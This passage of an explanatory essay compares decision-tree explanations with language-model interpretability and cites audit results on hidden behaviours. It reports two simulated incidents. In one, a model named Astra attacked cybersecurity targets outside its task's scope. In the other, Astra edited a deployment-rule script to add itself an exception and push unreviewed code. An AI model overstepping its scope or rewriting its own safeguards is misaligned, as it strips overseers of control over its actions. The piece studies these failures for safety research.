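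Nanda has since become more pessimistic about complete understanding. Wiblin, who interviewed him for the organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead". Some interpretability researchers now choose specific safety problems and measure whether their tools help solve them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues for this approach. A reply to it objects that people can rarely predict how a major scientific breakthrough will be useful. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that tools which describe a network's internal numbers in words can produce made-up accounts of the network's reasoning. Language models can also produce made-up accounts when they describe tree paths, but a program can check those descriptions against the tree.

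An older critique, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, argues that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. The average results in AuditBench support this, but Taylor and colleagues found that outside access was insufficient, which is a reason not to abandon the tools. Neither result comes close to Amodei's goal. Even with the best tool and ten guesses, the agent missed the hidden behaviour in 42% of attempts.

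### What carries over from trees

A tree's advantage is clearest when a reader wants to prove that something is absent. A reader of Marton and colleagues' lava-grid tree could rule out that the agent looked for the goal, because the tree is the whole program. Researchers who find no feature related to deception in a language model may have overlooked one. Similarly, a hint may still have decided the model's answer even if the chain of thought doesn't mention it.

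A solver also needs the program itself to give a guarantee that covers every state, because a paragraph of reasoning doesn't specify what the model will do with any other input.

Other lessons don't depend on the form of the explanation. The hint experiments apply the idea behind contrastive explanations and are a better test than asking whether an explanation sounds right. A true account of one step can also precede a bad outcome in a language model, as it does for Tree A at (12, 9). The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulation. In a subset of runs likely to lead it astray, its chain of thought always considered which targets were within the task's scope, but it often attacked targets outside it.

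Small rules can't replace a large model, but they can still be useful around it. For example, a company may let a software agent change its live product only from the main, reviewed version of the code. That rule is a tree with one split, and anyone can retrace its decisions. In one of OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, Astra ran into this rule while making an emergency change from an unreviewed version. The rule was easy to read, but Astra had permission to edit the script that contained it, so it added an exception and tried to go ahead with the change.
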